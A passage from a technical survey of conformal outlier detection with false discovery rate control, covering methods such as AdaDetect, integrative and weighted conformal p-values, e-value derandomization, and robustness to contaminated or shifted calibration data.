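A benchmark's value for judging screening performance depends on its share of outliers. Novello and colleagues describe the usual design as having equal numbers of inliers and outliers. Half of each batch were also outliers in the CIFAR-10 experiment on the boundary FDR, and 90% of the images available for testing on Stanford Dogs were outliers. With a perfect detector and α = 0.1, BH would use a p-value cutoff of about 0.053 if half of the batch were outliers, but about 0.00055 if 0.5% were. A benchmark with equal numbers therefore tests the detector at a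 cutoff almost 100 times as high as one with 0.5% outliers.

A realistic test would need many more inliers than most image benchmarks provide. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were used as inliers, only about five or six should fall beyond a cutoff of 0.00055, and no test images would be left for calibration. SVHN's extra images would be enough for several batches of 10,000 with separate calibration sets.

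## Scores that learn from the batch, from known outliers or from reused data

The standard method trains its detector only on inliers, so the detector can't learn how outliers tend to differ from them. The method must also split the clean data between training and calibration. Several newer methods train on the batch, on known outliers or on the calibration data. To remain valid, they must still treat the calibration inputs and the batch's inliers alike.

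### Training a classifier on the batch

Even unlabelled outliers in a batch provide information about what outliers look like. AdaDetect, a method from Marandon and colleagues, uses this information. Suppose an operator has 5,000 clean images of the handwritten digit 4 and a batch of 1,000 images, some of which are 9s. The operator sets aside 1,000 clean images for calibration, mixes them with the batch, and trains an ordinary two-class classifier to tell the other 4,000 clean images from the 2,000 in the mixture.

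The outlier score of an image is the classifier's estimated probability that the image belongs to the mixture. The 4s appear in both classes, so the classifier has little basis for separating them, but the 9s appear only in the mixture and tend to get higher scores. The operator ranks each of the batch's scores among the 1,000 calibration scores to get a conformal p-value, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) to the p-values.

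The standard method must keep calibration inputs out of training. AdaDetect can include them because it trains on the calibration inputs and the batch together, under the same label, so any distortion affects both. Formally, shuffling these combined inputs must not change the score function. Most training methods meet this condition because they minimise a sum of errors, which doesn't depend on the order of the inputs.

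Under this condition, swapping a calibration input with an inlier from the batch swaps their two scores and changes nothing else. The scores are therefore exchangeable given the outliers, as the proofs for BH and Storey's correction require. If no scores tie, the usual bound on the false discovery rate (FDR), αm0/m, still applies. The bound holds even for a bad classifier. For example, a classifier that memorised the mixture would find few outliers, because it would give high scores to calibration and batch inputs alike.

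### Why the mixture gives the right ranking

Let f₀(x) be the density of inliers and f₁(x) the average density of the outliers. The best inputs to flag are those with the largest f₁/f₀, where outliers are most common relative to inliers. Marandon and colleagues prove that ranking inputs this way finds the most outliers for a given limit on the ratio of expected false flags to expected flags, which is closely related to the FDR. Any score that increases with f₁/f₀ works equally well, because BH uses only the ranks.

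The classifier compares the clean training data with a mixture that consists mostly of inliers. If γ is the share of outliers in the mixture, the ratio of the two densities is

mixture density / f₀ = (1 − γ) + γ × f₁/f₀.

This increases with f₁/f₀, so the added inliers don't change the ideal ranking. A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, would learn an increasing function of this ratio if it had unlimited data and flexibility. The hinge loss used by support vector machines is less suitable in theory, because its ideal solution shows only which side of a boundary an input is on.

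The added inliers make the ranking harder to learn. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000 that includes 100 outliers, γ is 5%. Where outliers are 100 times as dense as inliers, the mixture is about six times as dense as the clean data. With five outliers instead of 100, it is only about 1.25 times as dense there, a difference a classifier could easily miss. Marandon and colleagues' theory guarantees near-optimal power only when the share of outliers is large compared with √(V/m), where V measures the complexity of the classifier. They acknowledge that a one-class detector may do better when outliers are very rare.

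### Digits, tables and stars

Marandon and colleagues compared AdaDetect with one-class detectors on six datasets. Each run used 5,000 clean inputs, a batch of 1,000 with 100 outliers, and α = 0.1. The table gives the average power over 100 runs.

| Dataset | One-class isolation forest | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 85% |
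| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% | 52% |

The average share of false flags was at most 10% for every method, but the choice of classifier mattered a great deal. The random forest was the best on four datasets but nearly useless on the other two. On the digits, AdaDetect with a convolutional network, a type designed for images, found 93% of the 9s. A one-class detector built on the same kind of network found 3%, so the gain came from training against the batch, not from better image features.

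AdaDetect was also tested on finding variable stars, whose brightness changes, in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, using four colour measurements per star. Variable stars have nearly the same colours as other stars, so the boundary between them is complicated. In batches of 100 stars, half of them variable, AdaDetect with a random forest had the highest power at α = 0.05, and did much better than using a score based on a star's distance from the average star. But variable stars make up only about 0.5% of the full labelled collection, so these batches were much easier to screen than a random sample of the sky would be.

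An operator can also use the data to choose the classifier's settings. AdaDetect tests each setting in a trial run that splits the clean training data again and treats the entire mixture of calibration and batch inputs as the batch, then keeps the setting that produces the most flags. The trial run doesn't distinguish calibration inputs from batch inputs, so the FDR guarantee still holds. For a neural network, this raised power from 52% to 74% on KDDCup99 but lowered it from 80% to 76% on the credit card data.

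AdaDetect's main practical drawback is delay. It can't flag anything until the whole batch has arrived, and each new batch requires a new round of training. This is acceptable for a nightly review of transactions, but not for a system that has to block a payment within seconds.

### Learning from known outliers

The obvious way to use known outliers, such as confirmed fraud cases or scans of rare tumours, is to train a two-class classifier to separate them from inliers, then calibrate its scores on held-out inliers. The p-values are valid, but the classifier can do worse than a one-class detector when known outliers are scarce or the data have many features.

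Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, combine the two approaches. In the basic version, one detector learns from inliers and another from known outliers, and some examples of each kind are held out. For each new input, the method takes four steps:

1. It computes a conformal p-value u₀ against the held-out inliers, which is small if the input looks unlike them.
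2. It computes a similar value u₁ against the held-out outliers, which is small if the input looks unlike those.
3. It divides u₀ by u₁.
4. It ranks this ratio among the ratios of the held-out inliers, with low ratios counting as unusual. The resulting p-value is called integrative.

Suppose two inputs both have u₀ = 0.02. The first resembles known outliers and has u₁ = 0.5, so its ratio u₀/u₁ is 0.04. The second resembles neither group and has u₁ = 0.01, so its ratio is 2. The first therefore ranks as much more suspicious, although the standard method would treat them the same.

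The ratio is not a valid p-value, because u₀ and u₁ depend on each other, but the final ranking produces a valid one. Validity requires only that a new inlier be exchangeable with the held-out inliers, so the known outliers don't have to resemble future ones.

The operator can also supply many detectors. The method pools the new input with the held-out inliers, then picks the detector whose median score differs most between this pool and the held-out outliers. It can also reverse a detector's scores if they tend to be less extreme for outliers than for inliers, as they did for every one-class detector in one set of simulations.

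The choice is safe because it treats the new input like any other member of the pool. Trying every detector and keeping the one with the most flags lacks this protection. When Liang and colleagues simulated this shortcut with up to 100 models, it flagged more than 10% of inliers at a p-value cutoff of 0.1, while the integrative method stayed within the 10% limit.

### Recovering control of the false discovery rate

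Because each input joins its own pool, the method ranks different inputs in a batch by slightly different rules. The proof that conformal p-values have the positive dependence BH needs (PRDS) therefore doesn't apply. Liang and colleagues instead use conditional calibration, a general technique that William Fithian and Lihua Lei developed for dependent p-values. It works as follows:

1. For each input i, add i to the held-out inliers and recompute the p-values of the other inputs. Set the p-value of i to zero, run BH, and let Rᵢ be the number of flags.
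2. Flag i provisionally if its actual integrative p-value is at most αRᵢ/m.
3. If the number of provisional flags is at least Rᵢ for every provisionally flagged input, keep them all. Otherwise, remove some at random.

Rᵢ is calculated without using the position of i within its pool, so it contains no information about that position. If i is an inlier, the probability that it is provisionally flagged, given Rᵢ, is therefore at most αRᵢ/m. When no removal is needed, a flagged inlier adds at most 1/Rᵢ to the false discovery proportion. On average, each inlier then contributes at most α/m, and the m0 inliers together contribute at most αm0/m. When removal is needed, the random removals preserve this bound.

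In simulations with batches of ten, conditional calibration was often almost as powerful as BH and usually much more powerful than the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. BH also met its FDR target in these simulations, but without a proof that it always does.

### When known outliers stop helping

Dividing by u₁ helps if inliers look clearly different from the known outliers. Liang and colleagues show that, for large batches and under some regularity conditions, it raises power if the average u₁ of an inlier is at most about 1/log(n₁ + 1), where n₁ is the number of held-out outliers. With 50 held-out outliers, this limit is about 0.25. If the second detector couldn't separate inliers from known outliers at all, the average would be about 0.5 and the condition would fail. The limit is fairly strict because some new outliers look unusual even among outliers, and dividing by their small u₁ makes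 them harder to flag.

Known outliers can also differ from the outliers in the batch. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) simulated this in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* by shifting half of the labelled outliers away from those in the batch. Integrative p-values did well without a shift, but as the shift grew, their power eventually fell below that of ordinary conformal p-values, which ignore the labels.

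Liang and colleagues tested integrative p-values on photographs of ten animal species, with hamsters and guinea pigs as inliers. One-class detectors did relatively well when there were few known outliers, while two-class classifiers did poorly when inliers greatly outnumbered known outliers. Integrative p-values often came close to the better of the two approaches and sometimes beat both. This is a strong result because they were compared with the best of six models of each type, chosen in hindsight. On thyroid and mammography data, however, the best two-class classifier did better. Half of the test inputs were outliers in all three experiments, so the results don't show how the method would perform when outliers are rare.

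### Averaging over many splits

Splitting the clean data at random also means that two analysts with the same data can flag different inputs. One analyst could even repeat the analysis with new splits and report the most attractive result. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) reduces this randomness by combining the results of many splits.

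P-values from different splits depend on each other, and valid ways of combining them tend to be very conservative. E-values, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, are easier to combine. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other.

For each split, Bashari and colleagues find a score cutoff by running a version of BH at a strict level, usually α/10. If C calibration scores reach the cutoff, each batch input that reaches it gets the value

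e = (n + 1) / (1 + C),

and every other input gets zero. They average each input's values over the splits and apply the e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced. This procedure flags the k inputs with the largest averages, for the largest k at which the kth-largest average is at least m/(αk).

For example, let n = m = 1,000 and α = 0.1, and suppose exactly one calibration score reaches the cutoff in each of ten splits. An input that reaches the cutoff in a split gets an e-value of about 500 for that split. Its average over the ten splits is about 450 if it reaches the cutoff in nine of them and about 50 if it does so in only one. Suppose 120 inputs have an average of 450 and a few others have an average of 50. To flag 120 inputs, e-BH requires each to have an average of at least about 83, so it flags the 120 inputs with an average of 450. It would flag the others only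 if it flagged at least 200 inputs in total.

If e-BH flags R inputs, each has an average e-value e of at least m/(αR), so 1/R ≤ αe/m. Adding this up over the flagged inliers shows that the false discovery proportion is at most α/m times the sum of all the inliers' e-values. The false discovery rate is therefore at most α if the expected value of this sum is at most m.

In a single split, the sum is (n + 1)V/(1 + C), where V is the number of inliers that reach the cutoff. The proof of BH by raising the threshold showed that V/(1 + C) has mean at most m0/(n + 1), so the sum has mean at most m0. Averaging over splits preserves this bound, so the FDR is at most α. An individual inlier's value can have a mean above 1, so these are not strictly e-values, but the bound on their sum is enough to control the FDR.

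The method also works with AdaDetect and can give more weight to splits in which the classifier separates the scores well. Bashari and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 100 features, using 1,000 training inputs, 1,000 calibration inputs and batches of 1,000 with 10% outliers. With ten splits, it gave more consistent flags than AdaDetect and kept the FDR within its target. It could also find more outliers than AdaDetect when they were easy to detect, but it found fewer when they were hard to detect, because AdaDetect's true discoveries then varied from split to split almost as much as its false ones.

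### Using every clean input for calibration

Averaging makes the flags more consistent, but each split still has only part of the clean data for calibration. The original, "full" conformal method needs no split because it retrains the detector for each new input. But as Bashari and colleagues point out, its p-values depend on each other in complicated ways, which makes it hard to control the FDR without either a large loss of power or a great deal of computation. In *Full-conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2025) use e-values instead, since e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence.

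Cross-validation lets every clean input serve for both training and calibration. It divides the clean data into, say, ten folds and trains ten detectors, each without one fold. Each clean input then gets its score from the detector that did not train on it. Liang and colleagues proved that the p-values are exactly valid in a version that also puts the new input into the folds, so that the procedure treats it like the clean inputs. But this version requires a new round of training for every input tested.

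Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, study cheaper versions that leave the new input out of training. They compare three ways of reusing the clean data:

- ten-fold cross-validation;
- leave-one-out, which trains one detector for each clean input, using all the others;
- the bootstrap, which trains 100 detectors on random samples drawn with replacement and scores each clean input using only the detectors that did not train on it.

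These methods lack the exact finite-sample guarantee. Each clean input helps train the detectors that score other clean inputs, but the new input trains none of them, so the scores are not exchangeable. Hennhöfer and Preisach do not claim that the p-values are PRDS. The more careful variants compare each clean input's score with the new input's score from the same detector. The simpler variants score the new input with a final detector trained on all the clean data, so they also assume that this detector behaves much like the others.

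The experiments used eight datasets from ADBench with α = 0.1 and about 10% outliers. The table gives the power of a nearest-neighbour detector on the four smallest, using the more careful variants.

| Dataset | Ordinary split | Ten-fold | Bootstrap | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 7.2% | 58.6% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
| Ionosphere | 0.6% | 25.9% | 24.8% | 27.5% |
| WDBC | 38.2% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 77.2% |
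| Breast | 34.7% | 73.9% | 77.0% | 76.6% |

Much of this gain comes from lowering the smallest possible p-value. WBC has only 223 inputs, and the experiment used half of its inliers for training and calibration. An ordinary split therefore left at most about 55 calibration points, while the other methods had about twice as many. The gains were usually small on the larger datasets. Other detectors benefited less consistently, and with an isolation forest on Musk, ten-fold cross-validation lowered power from 8.1% to 0.3%.

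Only one tested combination clearly exceeded the FDR target. On Musk, the simpler bootstrap variant had an FDR of 18.9% with the iNNE detector. The ordinary split had an FDR of 8.6% with the same detector and already found every outlier, so reusing the data brought no benefit. The more careful variants may be worth the weaker guarantee for an operator with a hundred clean inputs, but an operator with thousands has little reason to give up the exact guarantee.

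### Using time, place and other side information

Outliers often cluster; for example, attacks on a computer network may come mostly in the afternoon. An operator who knows this could apply a looser threshold then, but treating afternoon inputs differently from morning ones breaks the exchangeability of the scores. Learning the pattern from the batch itself makes the problem worse.

Sun and colleagues solve this by pairing inputs. Their method sets aside m extra clean inputs, called the mirror set, and matches each batch input with one of them. It computes conformal p-values for both members of a pair and divides both by the same weight, which is larger at times or places where outliers seem common. If the batch input is an inlier, the two members are equally likely to have the lower value. This holds for any weight, as long as the weights don't depend on which member came from the batch.

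The pairs also provide an estimate of the number of false flags. Suppose the operator flags every batch input whose weighted value is at most t and lower than its partner's. An inlier is as likely to lose to its partner as to beat it, so the number of mirror inputs that win with a value of at most t estimates the number of false flags. The estimated share of false flags is

(1 + mirror inputs that win with a value ≤ t) / (batch inputs that win with a value ≤ t).

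The method uses the largest t at which this estimate is at most α, and Sun and colleagues prove that the FDR is then at most α. They also give each input a "structure-adaptive conformal q-value", the lowest target FDR at which the method would flag it.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must flag at least 1/α inputs or none. At α = 0.05, that means at least 20 or none, however large the calibration set is. When the method learns the weights from the batch, it also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, as AdaDetect does.

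Sun and colleagues tested the method on network traffic recorded between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., with 1,000 attacks in each batch and α = 0.05. The attacks were concentrated in certain hours. With the same type of classifier, their method found more attacks than AdaDetect, especially when attacks made up only about 4% of the batch. It also used much more clean data. In these larger batches, the mirror set used at least 25,000 of the 30,000 clean inputs, leaving at most 2,500 each for training and calibration.

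The guarantee assumes that side information affects where outliers occur but not what inliers look like. If normal traffic at noon differs from normal traffic at 9 a.m., a mirror input from another hour is not a valid comparison. An alternative is to test whether an input is unusual given its covariates, such as the time or place of a measurement. A temperature of 30 °C may be ordinary in July but not in January.

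Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*. They give more weight to calibration inputs whose covariates are similar to the test input's, and use the resulting p-values to detect conditional outliers with finite-sample control of the FDR. Localizing the comparison leaves less relevant calibration data. If an operator had 1,000 temperature readings spread evenly over the year and compared a new July reading only with the roughly 83 from July, its p-value could not fall below about 0.012.

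## Tests with contaminated or shifted calibration data

The guarantees described so far assume that the calibration set contains only inliers and that the inliers in the batch come from the same population. Operators often can't be sure of either assumption. A bank's file of legitimate transactions may include undetected fraud, and a hospital may calibrate its detector on one scanner and later buy another.

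### Outliers hidden in the calibration set

Outliers hidden in the calibration set usually have high scores, so they raise the p-values of new inputs. Suppose ten of 999 calibration inputs are unnoticed outliers, and every outlier, hidden or new, outscores every inlier. With a clean calibration set of the same size, a new outlier would get p = 0.001. If five of the hidden outliers outscore it, its p-value rises to 0.006.

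With ten outliers hidden in the calibration data, a single test at p ≤ 0.01 still works fairly well. It misses a new outlier only if all ten hidden ones score higher. If new and hidden outliers have the same score distribution, this happens one time in eleven. With 50 hidden outliers, however, the test flags only about 20% of new ones.

Batch screening loses power at much lower contamination rates. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains ten outliers and α = 0.1. With a clean calibration set, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) flags all ten. If ten hidden outliers make up 1% of the calibration set, BH can flag any of the batch's outliers only if all ten score higher than every hidden one, which has a probability of about 1 in 185,000.

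The effect on false alarms is usually harmless. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, bound the false-alarm rate for a calibration set with n₀ inliers and n₁ hidden outliers. If h is the expected share of hidden outliers that score above the cutoff for p ≤ α, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (h − α).

The test therefore stays valid whenever h is at least α, so hidden outliers only need to exceed the cutoff about as often as inliers do. In the example with ten hidden outliers, h is 0.9, and the bound falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

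The test can lose its validity if hidden outliers score lower than inliers, either because the detector is poor or because an adversary plants ordinary-looking outliers. The effect on a single test is limited, because each low-scoring hidden outlier adds one to the denominator of the p-value and nothing to the numerator, which at worst makes the p-value slightly too small. Even if all the hidden outliers score low, the false-alarm rate is at most α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), which is about 2.1% with 5% contamination and α = 2%.

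### Cleaning with a few labels

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration inputs to remove contamination also deletes inliers that look unusual, so similar inliers in the future will get p-values that are too small.

Bashari and colleagues instead have someone check the m highest-scoring of the n calibration inputs. Their method, Label-Trim, removes only the confirmed outliers. They prove that the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1) if the remaining outliers tend to score high and m is at most α(n + 1). With α = 2% and m = 50, the second condition requires about 2,500 calibration inputs.

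The condition on m doesn't seem essential. Since the method removes only confirmed outliers, every inlier still counts towards the p-value, and the bound α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) holds for any number of labels. In an experiment on the Shuttle data, the false-alarm rate also stayed within its target when the number of labels exceeded the limit.

The researchers tested the method on three tabular datasets and on six image datasets with CIFAR-10 photographs as the inliers. They contaminated the training data at the same rate as the calibration data. The table shows averages over the image datasets at α = 1%. In each cell, the first number is the false-alarm rate and the second is power relative to leaving the calibration set alone.

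| Treatment of the calibration set | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 1.00 | 0.5%, 1.00 | 0.4%, 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores unchecked | 1.7%, 1.66 | 2.7%, 2.79 | 3.6%, 4.16 |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.52 | 0.8%, 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier (not possible in practice) | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.55 | 0.9%, 1.96 |

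With fifty labels, the test recovered nearly all the power lost at 1% and 3% contamination, and most of it at 5%. Deleting the highest calibration scores without checking them makes the test flag up to 3.6 times as many inliers as intended, which is the only reason its power appears even higher.

Using the 50 labels on a random sample to build a small but clean calibration set gave no power. With at most 50 calibration points, no p-value can be below about 0.02, so no input can be flagged at a threshold of 0.01.

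On Shuttle, the gain from Label-Trim was largest when α was below the contamination rate. Hidden outliers mostly distort the top few percent of the scores, so they matter less when α is larger. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure often uses cutoffs far below 1%, where hidden outliers should do the most harm, but these experiments tested inputs one at a time and did not measure the false discovery rate (FDR).

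### When the inliers themselves change

Suppose a hospital wants to find scans with something wrong in them. It calibrates its detector on scans from one scanner and then installs another. Every scan from the new scanner is an outlier by the definition used so far, so a test that flags many of them is working correctly, even if there is nothing wrong in those scans.

If the scores of ordinary scans follow a normal distribution, and the new scanner raises them by one standard deviation, the rule p ≤ 0.01 flags 9.2% of ordinary scans instead of 1%. In a batch of 950 ordinary scans and 50 with a real problem, the rule flags about 88 ordinary scans. Even if it also catches all 50 problems, 64% of the flagged scans are ordinary.

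The FDR guarantee still holds here, but only trivially. It limits the share of flags that come from the old population, and the batch contains no inputs from that population, so the FDR is zero whatever BH flags. To count harmless flags as errors, we have to change the null hypothesis. Let P be the distribution of the calibration inliers and Q the distribution of ordinary inputs after the change. An inlier is now an input drawn from Q, and unweighted BH doesn't guarantee FDR control under this definition.

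### Weighted conformal p-values

If P and Q contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, the operator can reweight the calibration data. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the density of x under Q divided by its density under P. The weighted conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (w(new input) + total weight of calibration inputs with scores ≥ the new score) / (w(new input) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

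When all the weights are equal, the weighted p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this kind of weighting for conformal prediction in 2019. In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) developed it for screening many inputs, including for outliers.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration scans come from younger patients and 200 from older ones, but the detector now has to serve a clinic where 60% of patients are older. The weight of a younger patient's scan is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the weight of an older patient's scan is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If eight older and two younger patients' calibration scans outscore a new scan from an older patient, its ordinary p-value is 11/1,001, or 0.011. Its weighted p-value is

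(3 + 8 × 3 + 2 × 0.5) / (3 + 1,000) = 0.028.

The scan looks less unusual once the calibration set reflects the clinic's patients.

The proof is a weighted version of the rank argument. We pool a new inlier with the n calibration inputs. If we know the n + 1 inputs but not which one is new, the probability that a given input is the new one is proportional to its weight. We call an input extreme if it and the others scoring at least as high hold at most a share t of the total weight. All extreme inputs score at least as high as the lowest-scoring extreme input, so together they hold at most a share t of the weight. The new input has p ≤ t exactly when it is extreme, which therefore happens with probability at most t.

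Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common measure is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the clinic example it is 500, half the actual number of scans. The smallest possible p-value also depends on the input. It is 0.0005 for a younger patient and 0.003 for an older one, so an outlier from a group that was rare in the calibration data is harder to flag.

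### What reweighting cannot fix

The calibration data must cover the new population. If some inputs that are possible under Q never occur under P, their likelihood ratio is infinite, and reweighting the existing data cannot show how they score. The method therefore cannot be used for a new scanner whose images look unlike any from the old one. Hennhöfer and colleagues also point out that the method assumes what counts as normal for inputs with given features stays the same. It can correct for a larger share of older patients, but not for a change in what a normal scan of an older patient looks like.

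A gap in coverage can be easy to miss. Hennhöfer and Preisach measure the overlap between P and Q by the probability mass they share, from 0% for distributions with nothing in common to 100% for identical ones. In one of their simulations, a region contained 5% of the new inliers but none of the calibration distribution, so the weights were undefined even though the overlap was 95%. When they gave the region 0.05% of the calibration distribution, the weights were defined, but a calibration set of 500 had a 78% chance of containing no input from it.

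### Why BH loses its guarantee

Ordinary conformal p-values satisfy PRDS, the form of positive dependence that BH needs, but Jin and Candès prove that weighted ones do not always satisfy it. Ordinary p-values tend to shrink together when the calibration scores are low. A small weighted p-value can instead result from the weights of the calibration inputs, which can make other p-values larger. This is most likely when unusual-looking inputs also have large weights.

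The clinic example can show this with a single calibration scan. Suppose every older patient's scan scores higher than every younger patient's. If the first of two new inliers has a p-value of 0.5, the second has a p-value of 1 with probability 26%. If the first p-value is 0.86, that probability falls to 20%, and PRDS does not allow it to fall as the first p-value rises.

BH can still control the FDR without PRDS. Jin and Candès prove that BH on weighted p-values does so in the limit of a large calibration set if the weights are bounded, and the FDR stayed within its target in all their experiments. But *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that BH on these p-values does not control the FDR in finite samples in general, and derives an upper bound on the FDR.

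### Selection with pruning

Jin and Candès propose weighted conformalized selection to restore an exact guarantee. It resembles the conditional calibration that Liang and colleagues used for integrative p-values, except that each input i joins the calibration set with its weight. As before, Rᵢ is the number of flags when BH runs with the p-value of i set to zero. The procedure provisionally flags i if its weighted p-value is at most αRᵢ/m, then prunes these flags because Rᵢ may differ from the number of inputs flagged.

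The simplest pruning rule finds the largest r for which at least r provisionally flagged inputs have Rᵢ ≤ r, and keeps those inputs. Suppose three inputs are provisionally flagged, with Rᵢ equal to 3, 3 and 4. Only two have Rᵢ ≤ 3, and only three have Rᵢ ≤ 4, so no r works and the rule keeps nothing.

"Homogeneous" pruning is less strict. It multiplies every Rᵢ by one random number between 0 and 1 before applying the same rule. In the example, it keeps all three flags if the random number is at most 0.75 and none otherwise. "Heterogeneous" pruning draws a separate random number for each input.

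With any of these rules, the FDR is at most αm0/m, where m0 is now the number of inputs in the batch that were drawn from Q. The proof assumes that the true weights are used and that all inputs, including the outliers, are independent.

Jin and Candès simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, 10% to 50% of them outliers, with 1,000 calibration points and a known shift. All three pruning rules met the FDR target and had nearly the same power as BH on weighted p-values. Jin and Candès also used records of 41,188 calls from a bank's marketing campaign, treating the roughly 11% that succeeded as outliers. They sampled the test calls to overrepresent older, married and educated people. BH and weighted selection disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 test calls.

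Pruning can matter much more when fewer inputs stand out. In a simulation of a related task, finding people who benefit from a treatment, the simplest pruning rule never selected anyone with 250 calibration points and 100 test inputs. Jin and Candès therefore recommend the two random rules.

With random pruning, the same data can produce different flags on a second run. E-values can avoid this. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) defines weighted conformal e-values and aims to recover the lost power without random pruning. Lee and colleagues extend their full-conformal e-values to shifted inliers and still control the FDR.

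### Estimated weights

Sometimes the operator knows the weights exactly. For example, if a company included extra women in its reference data to balance the sexes, its sampling rates determine the likelihood ratio. More often, the operator has to estimate the ratio, commonly by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier's odds that an input is new are three to one after correcting for the sizes of the two samples, the estimated weight is 3.

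Jin and Candès bound the cost of estimation errors. Let γ be the largest factor by which any estimated weight is too high or too low. If the operator estimates the weights on separate data, weighted selection satisfies

FDR ≤ α × E[γ² / (1 + α(γ² − 1)/m)].

In a large batch, the bound is about αγ². With α = 0.1, errors of up to 10% raise it to about 12%, and errors of up to a factor of two raise it to about 40%. Because γ is the worst error over all possible inputs, one badly estimated region can make the bound useless. The operator also can't calculate γ without knowing the true weights.

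If the operator trains the classifier on the batch being tested, the training data are no longer separate and the bound doesn't apply. The classifier may also learn to give large weights to the outliers in the batch, which makes them harder to flag.

### What weighting costs in power

Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated batches of 1,000 inputs with 50 outliers, using a detector with an AUROC of 0.983 and α = 0.1. They kept the scores of the new inliers and outliers fixed and changed only the source of the calibration data, which was either the old population, with exact weights, or the new one. Both versions used homogeneous pruning. The table gives power at 50% overlap in the "score-linked" design, where the shifted feature also affects the outlier score.

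| Calibration points | Old population, exact weights | New population |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 55.9% |
| 5,000 | 45.4% | 61.0% |

Five thousand reweighted points from the old population were less useful for calibration than 1,000 points from the new one, partly because high-scoring inliers were scarce in the old data. The operator needs 299 calibration points from the new population, but 5,775 from the old one, to have a 95% chance of including at least one input above the 99th percentile of the new inliers' scores.

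That can't be the whole explanation, because power was even lower in a second design where the shifted feature had no effect on the scores, so the old calibration data represented the new scores perfectly. Power with 1,000 weighted points was 16.8% in that design, although the weights and effective sample size were the same as in the first. Unweighted BH would have been valid there, and in a similar simulation its power was 57.0%, compared with 32.4% for weighted selection before pruning and 16.5% after. Pruning was needed to meet the FDR target, because the estimated FDR before pruning was 11.5%.

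The results also followed an all-or-nothing pattern that the average does not show. With 1,000 weighted points, the procedure found no outliers in more than half of the runs. Homogeneous pruning uses one random number for the whole batch, which probably explains much of this pattern. But the other rules did worse in the second design, where heterogeneous pruning had a power of 3.5% and the simplest rule had a power of zero.

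### Strong shifts on real data

Hennhöfer and Preisach also created shifts in the eight ADBench datasets they had used to study power. They assigned inliers to the old or new population according to the main directions of variation in the data, then screened batches of 100 inputs with five outliers, using 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1. The log-odds of belonging to the new population rose steadily along one direction in the "linear" version and depended on the product of the positions along two directions in the "nonlinear" version. At the strongest setting, the median overlap was 44%. The table gives median results over 24 combinations of dataset and detector. The two versions with estimated weights used 250 extra inliers from each population to fit them.

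| Method | FDR, linear shift | Power, linear shift | FDR, nonlinear shift | Power, nonlinear shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted BH | 24.8% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Weighted selection, true weights | 5.1% | 10.8% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
| Weighted selection, logistic regression | 5.7% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Weighted selection, random forest | 6.8% | 11.7% | 5.9% | 11.4% |

Under the linear shift, unweighted BH had a median FDR of 2.48 times its target, and the excess was too large to be sampling error in 15 of the 24 combinations. Weighted selection had a median FDR within the target but found only about a third as many outliers.

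A poor weight estimate can push the FDR above its target, as the nonlinear shift shows. Logistic regression assumes a linear pattern, so it estimated the weights well under the linear shift and badly under the nonlinear one. There, its FDR clearly exceeded the target in seven of the 24 combinations, although its median of 9.4% looks acceptable. More data barely improved its weight estimates. The random forest did better but still clearly exceeded the target in four combinations. An operator who doesn't know the true weights can't tell from the data which kind of shift is present.

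Capping very large weights makes small p-values easier to reach, but it also changes the population that the calibration set represents. In a simulation with an extreme shift, a low cap raised power from 1.7% to 87.5% but raised the FDR to 74%.

For a mild shift, it may be reasonable not to correct for the shift at all. In a separate experiment on the same datasets, with an overlap of about 83% and 2,000 calibration points, median power was 9.9% for unweighted BH, 8.1% with true weights and 5.2% with estimated weights. Across all the mild shifts and calibration sizes in that experiment, unweighted BH clearly exceeded its FDR target in only five of 360 configurations, all with the same dataset and detector.

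### Reweighting or fresh calibration data

A fresh calibration set from the new population is the better choice whenever the operator can get one. With it, the operator gets the ordinary p-values and BH guarantee without estimating weights or pruning. It also works when the old data don't cover the new population. The p-values are valid with any detector, so the operator doesn't have to retrain it. Retraining may improve power, though.

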